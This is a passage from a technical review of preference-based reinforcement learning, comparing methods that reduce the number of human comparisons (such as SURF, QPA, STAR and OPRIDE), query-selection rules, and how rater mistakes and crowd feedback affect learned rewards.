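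Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, and tested each on nine tasks. SDP significantly improved either the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations. Chance alone would produce about four such results, because each combination was tested twice at the 5 percent level. The unmodified methods received the same random data, so the gain comes from how SDP uses the data, not from extra data. The other 13 combinations showed no significant difference, but with only five runs each, a small loss would be easy to miss.

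They also recruited 16 people, who gave 40 comparisons to train an agent to swing up a pendulum and 48 for a task with a pole on a cart. SDP significantly beat PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final score or learning speed. Although the tasks were deliberately easy, a session took 1 to 1.5 hours.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that the rater would like any clip that nobody has judged. During training, they pull the predicted rewards of unjudged clips towards those of clips that won a comparison and away from those that lost. They object to pseudo-labels because a label of "first" or "second" discards the size of the predicted difference. Their method also teaches the reward model how many actions separate one state from another, which needs no labels. With 1,000 comparisons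 on Quadruped, the method matched training on the true reward, scoring about 980, while PEBBLE scored about 400. With 10,000 comparisons on the sweeping task, it succeeded almost every time, while SURF succeeded about 75 percent of the time. They took SURF's results from Park and colleagues instead of rerunning it, and they tested only these two tasks. They also point out that SURF's published results show no gain over PEBBLE on Quadruped.

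The two assumptions don't quite contradict each other, because SDP labels the output of a random policy, whereas Verma and colleagues use clips from an agent that is already learning. Still, neither assumption can be true of every clip. Some of the random steps on Quadruped earned close to the maximum reward of 1, and SDP labelled them zero. The later comparisons apparently corrected such errors, or at least kept them from doing visible harm. That is plausible when a task has one goal and random movement rarely achieves it. In a home, much of what an untrained robot does is acceptable, such as standing still while someone sleeps. Labelling all of it as the worst possible behaviour would give the raters many errors to correct.

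### Getting by on a hundred comparisons

With very few answers, the reward model can also become too sure of them. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, point out that the standard loss is never satisfied. However far the chosen clip is ahead, a wider gap always lowers the loss a little more. Their method, SEER, softens each label, so that the chosen clip counts as the winner with a weight of $1-\lambda$ and the other with $\lambda$. The best possible gap between the reward sums is then finite:

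$$\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, the gap between the two clips' scores is about 2.9, and training narrows any larger gap. SURF instead selects pairs whose scores are already at least 4.6 apart and pushes them further apart.

SEER also corrects the agent's overestimates of reward. The policy relies on estimates of each action's long-run reward. For actions the agent has never tried, those estimates are guesses, and an algorithm that looks for the highest estimate tends to pick guesses that are too high. SEER therefore keeps a second estimate, based only on actions in memory, and penalises the policy for straying far from the actions that score well on it. On Cheetah, SEER reached 96 percent of the best score with 100 comparisons. Bai and colleagues also mention that SEER overtook PEBBLE on a construction task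 with 30 percent of the samples, but "samples" there seems to mean steps of experience, not comparisons.

A year later, largely the same team refined the method in *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). *STAR* used 100 comparisons on each of Cheetah, Window Open and a button-pressing task, 200 on Walker, 1,000 on Quadruped and 4,000 on the sweeping task. The table gives each method's score as a share of SAC's score with the true reward. MRN (2022) adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's long-run estimates fit the teacher's answers.

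| Method | Three locomotion tasks | Three robot-arm tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 70% | 36% | 53% |
| SURF | 55% | 31% | 43% |
| MRN | 78% | 61% | 70% |
| STAR | 88% | 100% | 94% |

These are the strongest results in this group, but SURF does much worse here than in Park and colleagues' experiments. They found that SURF beat PEBBLE on Walker at every budget from 50 to 400, whereas here it does worse than PEBBLE on average. The scripted teacher and most of the tasks are the same, so the difference probably comes from the settings and budgets each team chose. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, and Bai and colleagues deliberately chose budgets too small for full performance. The table is therefore better evidence of how the methods perform with very little feedback than of how much feedback each one needs.

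Their own success rate for STAR on Window Open is also hard to reconcile with the table. The complete version succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without softened labels, 41 percent without the cautious estimate and 10 percent without either. If the agent with the true reward opens the window nearly every time, as it did for Park and colleagues, 65 percent is too low for an arm-task average of 100. Whichever figure is right, the drop to 10 percent is so large that both parts must matter a lot at this budget. On Cheetah, SURF overestimated the long-run reward by 32 percent and STAR by 7 percent, which supports the view that optimistic estimates were part of the problem.

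STAR also taught a backflip, a high jump, a prowl and a low march, using 50 human comparisons for each. This is the second backflip taught from 50 comparisons, so the first seems less likely to have been luck, but it again has no reported score or baseline.

The savings seem to shrink as the budget grows. Bai and colleagues found that tasks with more feedback worked best with less label softening, because the reward model was less prone to overfit. SURF's advantage on Walker was likewise largest with 50 or 100 comparisons. A fourfold or sixfold saving measured at a few hundred comparisons may therefore not hold for an agent that receives hundreds of thousands.

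### Learning the world before the goal

A newer approach makes far heavier use of unlabelled experience. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, start from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour with no rewards attached. Two networks, $F$ and $B$, learn from it where actions lead. Their product estimates how often an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ will later find itself in any other situation, with visits in the distant future counting for less. A reward function then corresponds to a vector $z$ of a few hundred numbers, and the system has already learned a policy for each $z$. The comparisons only have to find the right vector, by minimising

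$$-\log \frac{\exp(z^\top b^+)}{\exp(z^\top b^+) + \exp(z^\top b^-)}$$

where $b^+$ and $b^-$ are the averages of $B$ over the chosen and the rejected clip. This is the same choice formula as in 2017, except that the reward of a clip is now how well its average matches $z$. As long as the two networks stay fixed, the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false optimum.

Keeping the networks fixed limits the results in practice, because they learned about the world in general and may describe the current task poorly. Yang and colleagues therefore also adjust the networks, using the same comparisons. They report better results than earlier methods on walking, navigation and robot-arm benchmarks, often with substantially fewer labels. The idea suits a lifelong learner better than the others do, since such an agent would collect unlabelled experience anyway and could use it for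 every later goal. But the networks can only represent what the recordings contain, so they would have to keep learning as the agent reached new places.

Much of the saving in these methods also depends on work that isn't counted in the number of comparisons. *UBP2* (2026) makes this point about earlier methods that start from demonstrations, recorded experience or pretrained models, and learns everything from scratch as a more realistic test. Sometimes an expert does the uncounted work. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 comparisons on Window Open. PEBBLE struggled with so few, and a method that started from a rough reward did much better, but somebody had to write that reward by hand. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) cuts the teacher's answers by 50 to 80 percent by using a model already trained to connect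 images with text. SDP needs 50,000 extra steps of random movement, which would take about 33 minutes at the speed of the clips in that study. That is harmless in a simulator but not for a real robot in someone's kitchen.

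## How much does choosing the questions save?

Every answer takes a rater a few seconds, but some answers improve the reward model much more than others. Query selection tries to find the pairs of clips whose answers will improve it most, instead of drawing pairs at random. This takes computation but no extra human work, so any improvement over random selection reduces the rater time needed.

### What a question is worth

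The best question is the one whose answer would improve the agent most. Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of information. For a candidate pair of clips $q$, it is

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, V_y(\pi_y) - V(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the best policy given the answers so far, and $V(\pi)$ is its expected total reward. For each possible answer $y$, $\pi_y$ is the policy the agent would adopt after that answer, and $V_y(\pi_y)$ is that policy's expected total reward given $y$.

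Suppose a robot can walk, for an expected score of 600, or gallop, which scores 900 if the raters like galloping and 100 if they don't, with equal chances. Galloping averages 500, so the robot walks. If it could first ask whether the raters like galloping, it would gallop after a yes and score 900, or walk after a no and score 600. The average would rise to 750, so the question is worth 150 points. Asking whether rolling on the floor scores 50 or 250 is worth nothing, because the robot would walk either way, although the reward model would learn something from the answer.

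Nobody can compute this for an agent built from neural networks. Lee and colleagues explain in their PEBBLE paper that it would require averaging over everything the updated policy might do. Computing it directly would mean refitting the reward model and retraining the agent for both answers to every candidate pair. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs for each one they showed, so choosing 700 questions this way would take 14,000 extra training runs.

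### Disagreement, entropy and coverage

Practical rules instead pick questions whose answers are likely to change the reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers collected so far. The models' predictions tend to agree except where those answers leave the reward uncertain. Raters were shown the pairs on which the three predictions varied most, a rule known as disagreement sampling.

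PEBBLE added entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to a toss-up. If the predicted chance that the first clip wins is $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which peaks at one bit when $p$ is 50 percent.

The two rules can differ. In the table, pair A compares a clip of a four-legged robot crawling on its belly with one of it rocking on its back. Pair B shows two almost identical strides. The percentages are each reward model's predicted chance that the rater prefers the first clip.

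| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 37 points |
| Pair B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The average prediction is 50 percent for both pairs, so entropy sampling based on the average cannot separate them. Entropy sampling based on model 1 alone would pick pair B, because model 1 is already confident about pair A. Disagreement sampling picks pair A. If the rater prefers crawling, model 3 has to change a lot because it gave that answer only a 5 percent chance, while model 1 hardly changes. If the three models are equally likely to be right, the answer to pair A provides about 0.48 bits of information about which one is right. An answer to pair B provides none, because all three models make the same prediction.

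The *B-Pref* benchmark also includes coverage sampling, which spreads the questions so that every candidate pair is close to one of the chosen pairs. This guards against asking nearly the same question many times, a risk when software picks a hundred uncertain pairs at once. A hybrid rule first selects the uncertain pairs, then spreads its questions among them.

An ensemble multiplies the computation needed to train the reward model, which matters if the model is large. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a single network and estimates its uncertainty from how sharply the loss curves around the fitted weights of the last layer. Its rule for choosing questions combines two aims, asking about uncertain pairs and asking about pairs of strong candidates. When comparisons were used to find the lowest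 point of a two-dimensional mathematical test function, an even mixture needed the fewest questions over 38 runs, fewer than either aim alone. Minimizing a test function is much simpler than training a robot, but the result suggests that uncertainty shouldn't be the only criterion.

### When did uncertainty help?

Christiano and colleagues called disagreement sampling a "crude approximation" and found that on some tasks it produced a worse agent than asking random questions did. They tested this with scripted teachers and the same budgets as in their main experiments.

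In PEBBLE, the benefit of choosing questions depended on the task. Lee and colleagues gave each selection rule 1,400 scripted comparisons and averaged ten runs. Disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random questions on the four-legged Quadruped, but neither helped on Walker or Cheetah. On the robot-arm tasks, they made little difference to simple ones such as closing a drawer and generally improved results on the others.

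In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tested Quadruped again with 2,000 comparisons and again found the uncertainty rules best. Coverage sampling did no better than random questions and took longer to compute. They also tried a teacher that answers "tie" when two clips earn nearly the same reward. The uncertainty rules led to more ties than the other rules but still produced better agents. A tie can be informative, since a tie on pair A would show that models 1 and 3 were both wrong.

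Choosing the questions may help when there is a lot to get wrong. Quadruped has 58 measurements and 12 controls, while Walker has 24 and 6, so a random sample of clips may already show most of what Walker can do. If so, choosing the questions could help agents in the open world, though the evidence comes from a few simulated tasks.

The timing of the questions mattered less. Lee and colleagues compared asking the same number of questions in every session with asking more early or more late, and found no big gain from either change in most tasks.

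### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for these weak results. PEBBLE draws its clips from a memory of past behaviour, so many of them show things the agent no longer does, and these are often the clips on which the reward models disagree. In Pair A, for example, whether crawling beats rocking hardly matters once the robot walks upright. As with the question about rolling on the floor, the answer improves the reward model but not the agent.

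They showed this with a point that has to cross a square to reach a goal. The agent got only eight comparisons, each between two clips of five steps. Random and disagreement sampling mostly picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned faster when the clips came from its latest attempts. On Walker and Cheetah, they found that the current policy was unlikely to take the actions in the clips PEBBLE had selected.

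A short bound shows why errors elsewhere may not matter. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error over the situations the current policy visits, and $\alpha$ the average error in the agent's long-run estimates under that learned reward. The error in those estimates, measured against the true reward, is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With their value of 0.99, this is $100\epsilon + \alpha$. Errors in places the policy never visits do not appear at all. But the bound only covers how accurately the agent judges its current policy. To find a better one, it also has to judge actions that it doesn't take yet.

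Their method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. It draws questions at random from the most recent episodes only, ten of them on most tasks.
2. It takes half of the policy's training data from the same recent episodes.
3. It crops each judged pair into 20 shorter ones, an idea it borrows from SURF.

QPA uses one reward model instead of three. The table gives the average score over five runs with a scripted teacher.

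| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 | 812 |
| | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |

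The table lists each task with several numbers of comparisons, so it also shows roughly how many fewer QPA needed. With 60 comparisons, QPA scored higher than PEBBLE did with 150 on Walker or 140 on Cheetah, so it needed less than half as many. On Quadruped, QPA with 600 comparisons roughly equalled PEBBLE with 1,000, which is about 40 percent fewer. These ratios are approximate because the standard deviations between runs were often above 100 points. On three robot-arm tasks, QPA raised the success rate by only five to seven percentage points, well within the variation between runs.

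Only part of this comes from the choice of questions. Hu and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with only the first change, and report a considerable improvement on Walker and Cheetah. In their fuller tests, the first two changes worked best together, and cropping usually helped.

Misalignment probably doesn't explain the 2017 failures. Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy algorithms, such as those used in 2017, avoid the problem because their clips come from current behaviour. The problem arises when an agent keeps old experience, as PEBBLE does to reduce the feedback it needs. A lifelong learner with years of memories would have far more outdated clips to ask about.

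The remedy can delay important lessons, as the paper's opening illustration happens to show. A robot is trying to pick up blocks, and the question it puts to its overseer yields only the advice not to harm people. That doesn't help it learn to grasp, but it could be the most important answer of the day for a robot that works around people. QPA would not ask about harm until the robot had recently done something harmful or close to it. Setting some questions aside for other behaviour also has a drawback, since performance fell when Hu and colleagues drew 20 or 50 percent of them from the whole memory.

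### Seeking out behaviour worth asking about

Every rule so far chooses among clips that already exist. The method in *UBP2* also steers the agent towards behaviour that would make informative clips. It learns to predict what each action will lead to, imagines many short sequences of actions, and scores each one by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(\hat r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H \big(\hat q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\big)$$

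Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\hat q_H$ is the estimated long-run reward after the last imagined step. The three $\sigma$ terms are uncertainties about the reward, what happens next and the long-run estimate, and each $\lambda$ weights one of them. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. It therefore tries things that look good or that it knows little about. The planning horizon $H$ was 7 or 11 steps.

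UBP2 ranks questions by the average predicted chance that the first clip wins plus the standard deviation of that chance across its reward models. Pair A would score $0.50 + 0.37 = 0.87$ and pair B 0.50. A pair on which every model gives the first clip a 99 percent chance would score 0.99 and rank above pair A, even though the models would almost certainly learn nothing from the answer. Perhaps such questions check the clips that the reward model rates highest, where a mistake would do the most damage.

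On ten robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 scripted comparisons, the full system's success rate averaged 76.1 percent over the whole of training. The average fell to 69.3 percent without the selection rule, and to 62.6 percent without either the selection rule or any of the uncertainty terms. Two older methods, MRN and RUNE, averaged about 61 percent. In a separate test on difficult arm tasks, the selection rule also beat two uncertainty rules, disagreement and entropy sampling. Entropy sampling almost never succeeded at opening a door, although uncertainty rules had generally helped on such tasks in PEBBLE.

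These figures measure faster learning with a fixed budget, not how many comparisons the method saves. Results from camera images were weaker. UBP2 did about as well as its own simplified version on Walker, and the older methods beat both on Cheetah. Outside a simulator, an agent that seeks out situations where its reward model's predictions are uncertain could do damage before anyone answers a question. When the researchers reversed the bonus after training so that the agent avoided uncertainty, its success at opening a drawer fell from 77.7 to 30.8 percent.

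### Ten questions about stored recordings

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, avoid that risk by learning from a fixed collection of recordings. Their rule also comes closer to the ideal question, because it looks for disagreement about long-run value instead of immediate reward. For each reward model in an ensemble, they train a function $V$ that estimates the value of a recording. They then choose the pair $\tau_1, \tau_2$ that maximises

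$$\big| \big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big) \big|$$

over all pairs of value functions $i$ and $j$. Suppose $V_i$ gives the two recordings 8 and 3, and $V_j$ gives them 4 and 6. The result is $|4 - (-3)| = 7$, a good question, because the two functions rank the recordings in opposite order. If $V_j$ gave them 5 and 0 instead, the result would be 0. The two functions would then differ by a constant 3 points, which no comparison could reveal and which would not change the agent's choices.

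A script answered ten comparisons per task, which a person could do in under a minute. With those answers, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The next best method averaged 57.0, and one based on disagreement sampling averaged 30.4. On six mazes, the corresponding averages were 56.8, 52.8 and 27.1.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing questions while keeping the rest of the method the same. Across the seven arm tasks in this test, random questions averaged a score of 58, disagreement sampling 57 and the value-based rule 83. On inserting a peg, the three scores were 14, 10 and 79, but on pressing a button the value-based rule did no better than random questions. This is the clearest evidence so far that choosing the right rule can matter a great deal and that disagreement is often the wrong one.

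Part of OPRIDE's performance comes from the recordings, though. About 5 percent of them came from a program written to perform the task, with some noise added. Yang and colleagues also ran the same learning algorithm with a reward of zero everywhere, which requires no feedback. It averaged 37 across seven tasks, compared with 60 for OPRIDE. On the object-pushing task, it scored 57.5, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE. Algorithms of this kind stay close to recorded behaviour, so good recordings can help an agent perform well whatever the reward.

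The method also retrains its reward models and value functions after every answer, which is manageable for ten questions but not for ten thousand, unless raters answer in batches. A theorem in the paper suggests how the number of answers needed would grow. For an idealised version of the method, the part of the error due to limited feedback is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/K}$, ignoring logarithms, where $K$ is the number of comparisons and $d$ measures how complicated the possible reward functions are. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons. Even with a good rule for selecting questions, a tenfold increase in $d$ takes ten times as many comparisons to keep the bound the same.

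### Do the savings multiply?

The published savings do not necessarily multiply. PEBBLE needed at most two-thirds as many comparisons as the 2017 method, SURF needed about a sixth as many as PEBBLE on Window Open, and QPA needed at most two-fifths as many as PEBBLE on Walker. If these savings did multiply, the total would be $1.5 \times 6 \times 2.5$, or more than a twentyfold saving.

The product would be valid only if researchers had measured each saving on top of the previous one, on the same task, which they did not. SURF builds on PEBBLE, and Hu and colleagues ran both with disagreement sampling, following the original papers. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE therefore doesn't measure what disagreement sampling adds. QPA's factor of 2.5 is relative to PEBBLE, not SURF, and part of it comes from cropping, which SURF's sixfold figure already includes. On Walker, 60 comparisons with QPA did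 as well as somewhere between 100 and 150 with SURF, a saving of 1.7 to 2.5 times.

The individual factors are also unstable. SURF scored below PEBBLE in 6 of the 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues tested, including all three robot-arm tasks. In those cases, SURF's factor would be less than one.

The savings from different methods can also overlap. For example, exploring before the first question gives raters a more varied set of clips, which leaves less for a selection rule to improve. But methods can also reinforce each other, as when Hu and colleagues improved MRN further by restricting its questions to recent behaviour.

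To find the joint saving, someone would have to run every combination on the same tasks and count the comparisons each needs to reach the same score. The closest existing test, in *UBP2*, removes the method's four components one at a time. The average success rate falls by 0.6 points without the reward uncertainty, 6.3 without the uncertainty about what happens next, 1.8 without the long-run uncertainty and 6.8 without the selection rule. These losses add up to 15.5 points, compared with 13.5 when all four are removed together. The gains roughly add up in this one system, but they are gains in success rate, and nobody has converted them into comparisons saved.

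## Do the savings hold when real people answer?

Most of the savings described so far were measured with scripted teachers, which never make mistakes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of methods proposed between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them with anyone other than themselves. Even when PEBBLE learned a backflip from fifty comparisons, the researchers made those comparisons themselves.

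People make mistakes, which raises the number of comparisons an agent needs. They also judge by things the reward formula leaves out, and this can help or hurt.

### Human answers in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with human and scripted teachers. On the robot tasks, human answers were half as efficient as scripted ones at worst and equally efficient at best, so 700 human answers were as useful as 350 to 700 scripted ones. On most Atari games, human answers worked as well as the same number of scripted answers or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40 percent fewer scripted answers. In those cases, 5,500 human answers were as useful as about 3,300 scripted ones, so people would have to give about two-thirds more answers than a script to get the same result.

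Part of the shortfall may come from contractors making mistakes or disagreeing with others on the same run. Christiano and colleagues also mention that contractors worked at uneven rates, so their answers were concentrated in a narrow range of situations. A better work schedule could fix that without any change in the contractors' judgment. Some of the shortfall could also be chance, since each human result is a single run.

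Human feedback worked better than the script's on two tasks, Enduro and Ant. On both, people rewarded partial progress more usefully than the true reward did, though they weren't necessarily more accurate. For Ant, the instructions told raters to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, then at its speed. The task's own reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful to the learner. A script that followed the raters' rule might have done just as well on Ant.

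Christiano and colleagues made the standard robot tasks easier for people to judge by removing the penalty for large joint forces, because nobody can see torque in a video. An agent in the open world would need to limit many things that a short clip doesn't show, such as wear on its motors or the money it spends.

### What a wrong answer costs

A balanced two-way answer carries a full bit only if the rater never errs. If the rater picks the wrong clip with probability $e$, the information falls to

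$$1 - H(e) = 1 + e \log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

For an error rate of 10 percent, the entropy $H$ is $0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469$, which leaves about 0.53 bits.

| Error rate | Bits per answer | Answers needed to replace one perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |

Ibarz and colleagues found that 5 to 10 percent of their contractors' answers were wrong. At that rate, it takes 1.4 to 1.9 human answers to match one perfect answer. An error rate of 8 percent would be enough to explain the 40 percent loss on Atari, so mistakes may account for much of that loss, though the contractors' error rate and the Atari loss come from different studies.

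The table is a best case because it assumes a learner that knows the error rate and uses every answer ideally. A learner trained with the standard loss does worse. Suppose the reward model gives a 99 percent chance that a rater will prefer a clip of a robot walking to a clip of it falling. A correct answer raises that prediction with a weight of only 0.01, while a mistaken one lowers it with a weight of 0.99. If raters get one in ten of these easy pairs wrong, the prediction settles at 90 percent. The gap between the two reward sums is then only $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, however bad the fall is.

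Asking several people the same question wastes feedback unless a single wrong answer could do serious harm. A majority vote of three raters cuts a 10 percent error rate to 2.8 percent, but the result carries only 0.82 bits. Asking each rater a different question would yield 1.59 bits in total.

### Simulated mistakes

Lee and colleagues built flawed teachers into *B-Pref* to measure how they affect an agent. The teachers start from a modified version of the 2017 formula:

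$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\big)}$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the length of the clip. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip, and $\gamma$ sets how much the early steps count. A perfect teacher has an infinite $\beta$ and a $\gamma$ of 1. Each flawed teacher departs from this in one way:

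- The random teacher has a $\beta$ of 1. It often gets close calls wrong but rarely errs when one clip is much better.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, even on obvious pairs.
- The short-sighted teacher has a $\gamma$ of 0.9, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 percent of the weight.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer if neither clip earns enough reward.
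- The tie-declaring teacher calls a tie if the two clips earn nearly the same.

The last two teachers use a threshold of 10 percent of the agent's current average score for a clip of that length. If the agent earns 600 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 30 points per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 3 points.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and their PPO version of the 2017 method on two locomotion and two robot-arm tasks. With both methods, the random and mistaken teachers often led to poor performance. The skipping and tie-declaring teachers did not harm performance, and on Quadruped they produced better agents than the perfect teacher did. In discussing the results, the researchers mention no particular harm or benefit from short-sightedness.

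A teacher who withholds answers can beat one who is always right. This is probably because a forced choice between two nearly identical strides trains the reward model to exaggerate a tiny difference, while a tie trains it to predict similar rewards for both. If so, raters should be free to answer "tie" or "can't tell", as they were in 2017.

Wrong answers were harder to deal with. Lee and colleagues tried softening the labels by putting 95 percent of the weight on the chosen clip, but this barely helped on Walker with 500 comparisons from the mistaken teacher.

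### Paid crowds

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. They made 2,000 comparisons for each of 29 datasets, or 58,000 in total. The paper doesn't report the average time per answer, but the locomotion clips last four seconds, so watching every pair side by side takes at least 2.2 hours per locomotion dataset.

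Experts judged 300 clips from a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Crowd workers then judged clips from the same task in three settings. In the first, they had only a written description. In the second, they also saw five worked examples, and in the third, a filter also discarded labels below an accuracy threshold. Each addition raised accuracy significantly, and agreement with the experts reached 98 percent in the third setting.

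That rate would leave 0.86 bits per answer, but the task left little room for disagreement. Under the instructions, a car that finishes beats one that doesn't, a car that avoids a crash beats one that crashes, and otherwise the faster car wins. Lay people can evidently apply a short list of rules, but they might agree much less often about whether a household robot had been considerate. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), where the goal was human-like movement of robot hands, five labellers mostly shared the group's overall preferences but sometimes disagreed.

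Yuan and colleagues then trained agents on fixed recordings, with crowd answers, scripted answers or the true reward guiding the training. The table gives average scores over nine locomotion datasets, where 100 is expert performance. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are algorithms that learn from recordings. The transformer is a reward model that can give some moments of a clip more weight than others.

| Algorithm | Reward model | Crowd answers | Scripted answers | True reward |
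|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple network | 73 | 74 | 82 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69 | 70 | 82 |
| CQL | Simple network | 50 | 51 | 78 |
| CQL | Transformer | 56 | 52 | 78 |
| TD3BC | Simple network | 52 | 75 | 76 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 72 | 63 | 76 |

With IQL, it hardly mattered whether the crowd or the script answered. With TD3BC, the crowd's answers gave far worse results than the script's when the reward model was a simple network, but better results when it was a transformer. The effect of using real people therefore depends on the rest of the system, and no single conversion factor fits every method. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* similarly reports that one of its baselines did much worse with scripted answers than with human ones, while two other methods did about equally well with both.

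On each of five Atari games, agents trained on crowd answers had higher average scores than agents trained on scripted ones. The differences on Boxing, Enduro and Pong were smaller than the variation between runs, but on Breakout the average was 34 with crowd answers and 3 with scripted ones, compared with 80 for an agent trained on the true reward. In three driving tasks, the average success rate was 71 percent with crowd answers, 63 percent with scripted ones and 70 percent with a hand-written reward with eight terms.

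All these agents learned from recordings, and good recordings can make up for a poor reward, as with OPRIDE. The results may therefore understate how much wrong answers would harm an agent that learns by trial and error.

### When disagreement isn't error

The instructions for Walker told the crowd to mark down a robot that hopped on one leg, even if it had travelled further. A scripted teacher would usually prefer the hopping robot. If the final agent is scored by the true reward, raters who follow their instructions can look like bad raters.

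The same thing happened in *Residual Reward Models* without such instructions. Its five volunteers could see each clip's true reward as a guide for close calls. On some pairs, most of them still chose the clip with the lower reward because the other one looked clumsy or indirect.

This may also explain a result in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Over seven datasets, its method averaged 78.6 with scripted answers and 75.5 with human ones. On the robot-arm tasks, where four people from outside robotics gave the answers, the score was almost the same as with scripted answers. The largest drop, from 108 to 91, was on a Walker dataset whose human answers came from an existing collection. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes that collection's raters as domain experts who worked to specific criteria, so inexperience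 probably didn't cause the drop. The collection has only 100 to 500 pairs per locomotion dataset, and several papers reuse it, so their results with human feedback are less independent than they appear.

### Do well-chosen questions still help?

A method can need more answers when people respond than when a script does and still save as large a fraction of answers. To check whether it does, researchers have to ask people each method's questions.

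Yuan and colleagues tested this with 100 crowd comparisons on a Hopper dataset. Agents scored 43 when questions were chosen at random, 45 with entropy sampling and 63 with disagreement sampling. The same type of agent scored 87 with all 2,000 comparisons. Disagreement sampling helped with real raters, though this is one dataset with three runs per sampling rule. They ran the same test on a maze, but two of the three scores match, to two decimal places, scores the paper reports for different experiments, so that result may be a copying error.

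*CRED* (2026) asked 25 people six questions per task about a robot working at a table and a robot navigating. Its method designs the situations it asks about, and in most comparisons it recovered the true reward significantly more accurately than two other ways of generating questions. Muslimani and Taylor's study with 16 participants also found that pretraining on random behaviour helped. So these methods seem to save feedback when real people answer too, but none of these studies measured how many human comparisons each method needs to reach the same score.

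Mixing answers from different people did no obvious harm when they shared a goal. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people gave 100 answers each to teach an agent where to go in a maze. The best version of the method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 when trained on the true reward. An agent trained on the pooled answers did better than most agents trained on one person's answers, probably because the software had more judged pairs to choose from.

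Future tests could shuffle together clips from the methods being compared before people judge them, so that nobody can favour one method. *RIME* (2024) did this with five judges when comparing PEBBLE with its own method, which is designed to tolerate wrong answers.

### Scores, ratings and groups

Raters could also do more than choose between two clips. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores, especially on robot tasks. But Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people found ratings less effort than comparisons and had more success with them. The form of the rating may explain the difference, since sorting clips into a few classes is easier than putting an exact number on each one.

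In Kharyal and colleagues' method, a rater watches one clip at a time and assigns it to a class such as "bad" or "good". Training draws one clip from each class, ranks them by predicted reward and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and class. If clips from classes 0, 1 and 2 get ranks 1, 0 and 2, the loss is $(1 + 1 + 0)/3 \approx 0.67$.

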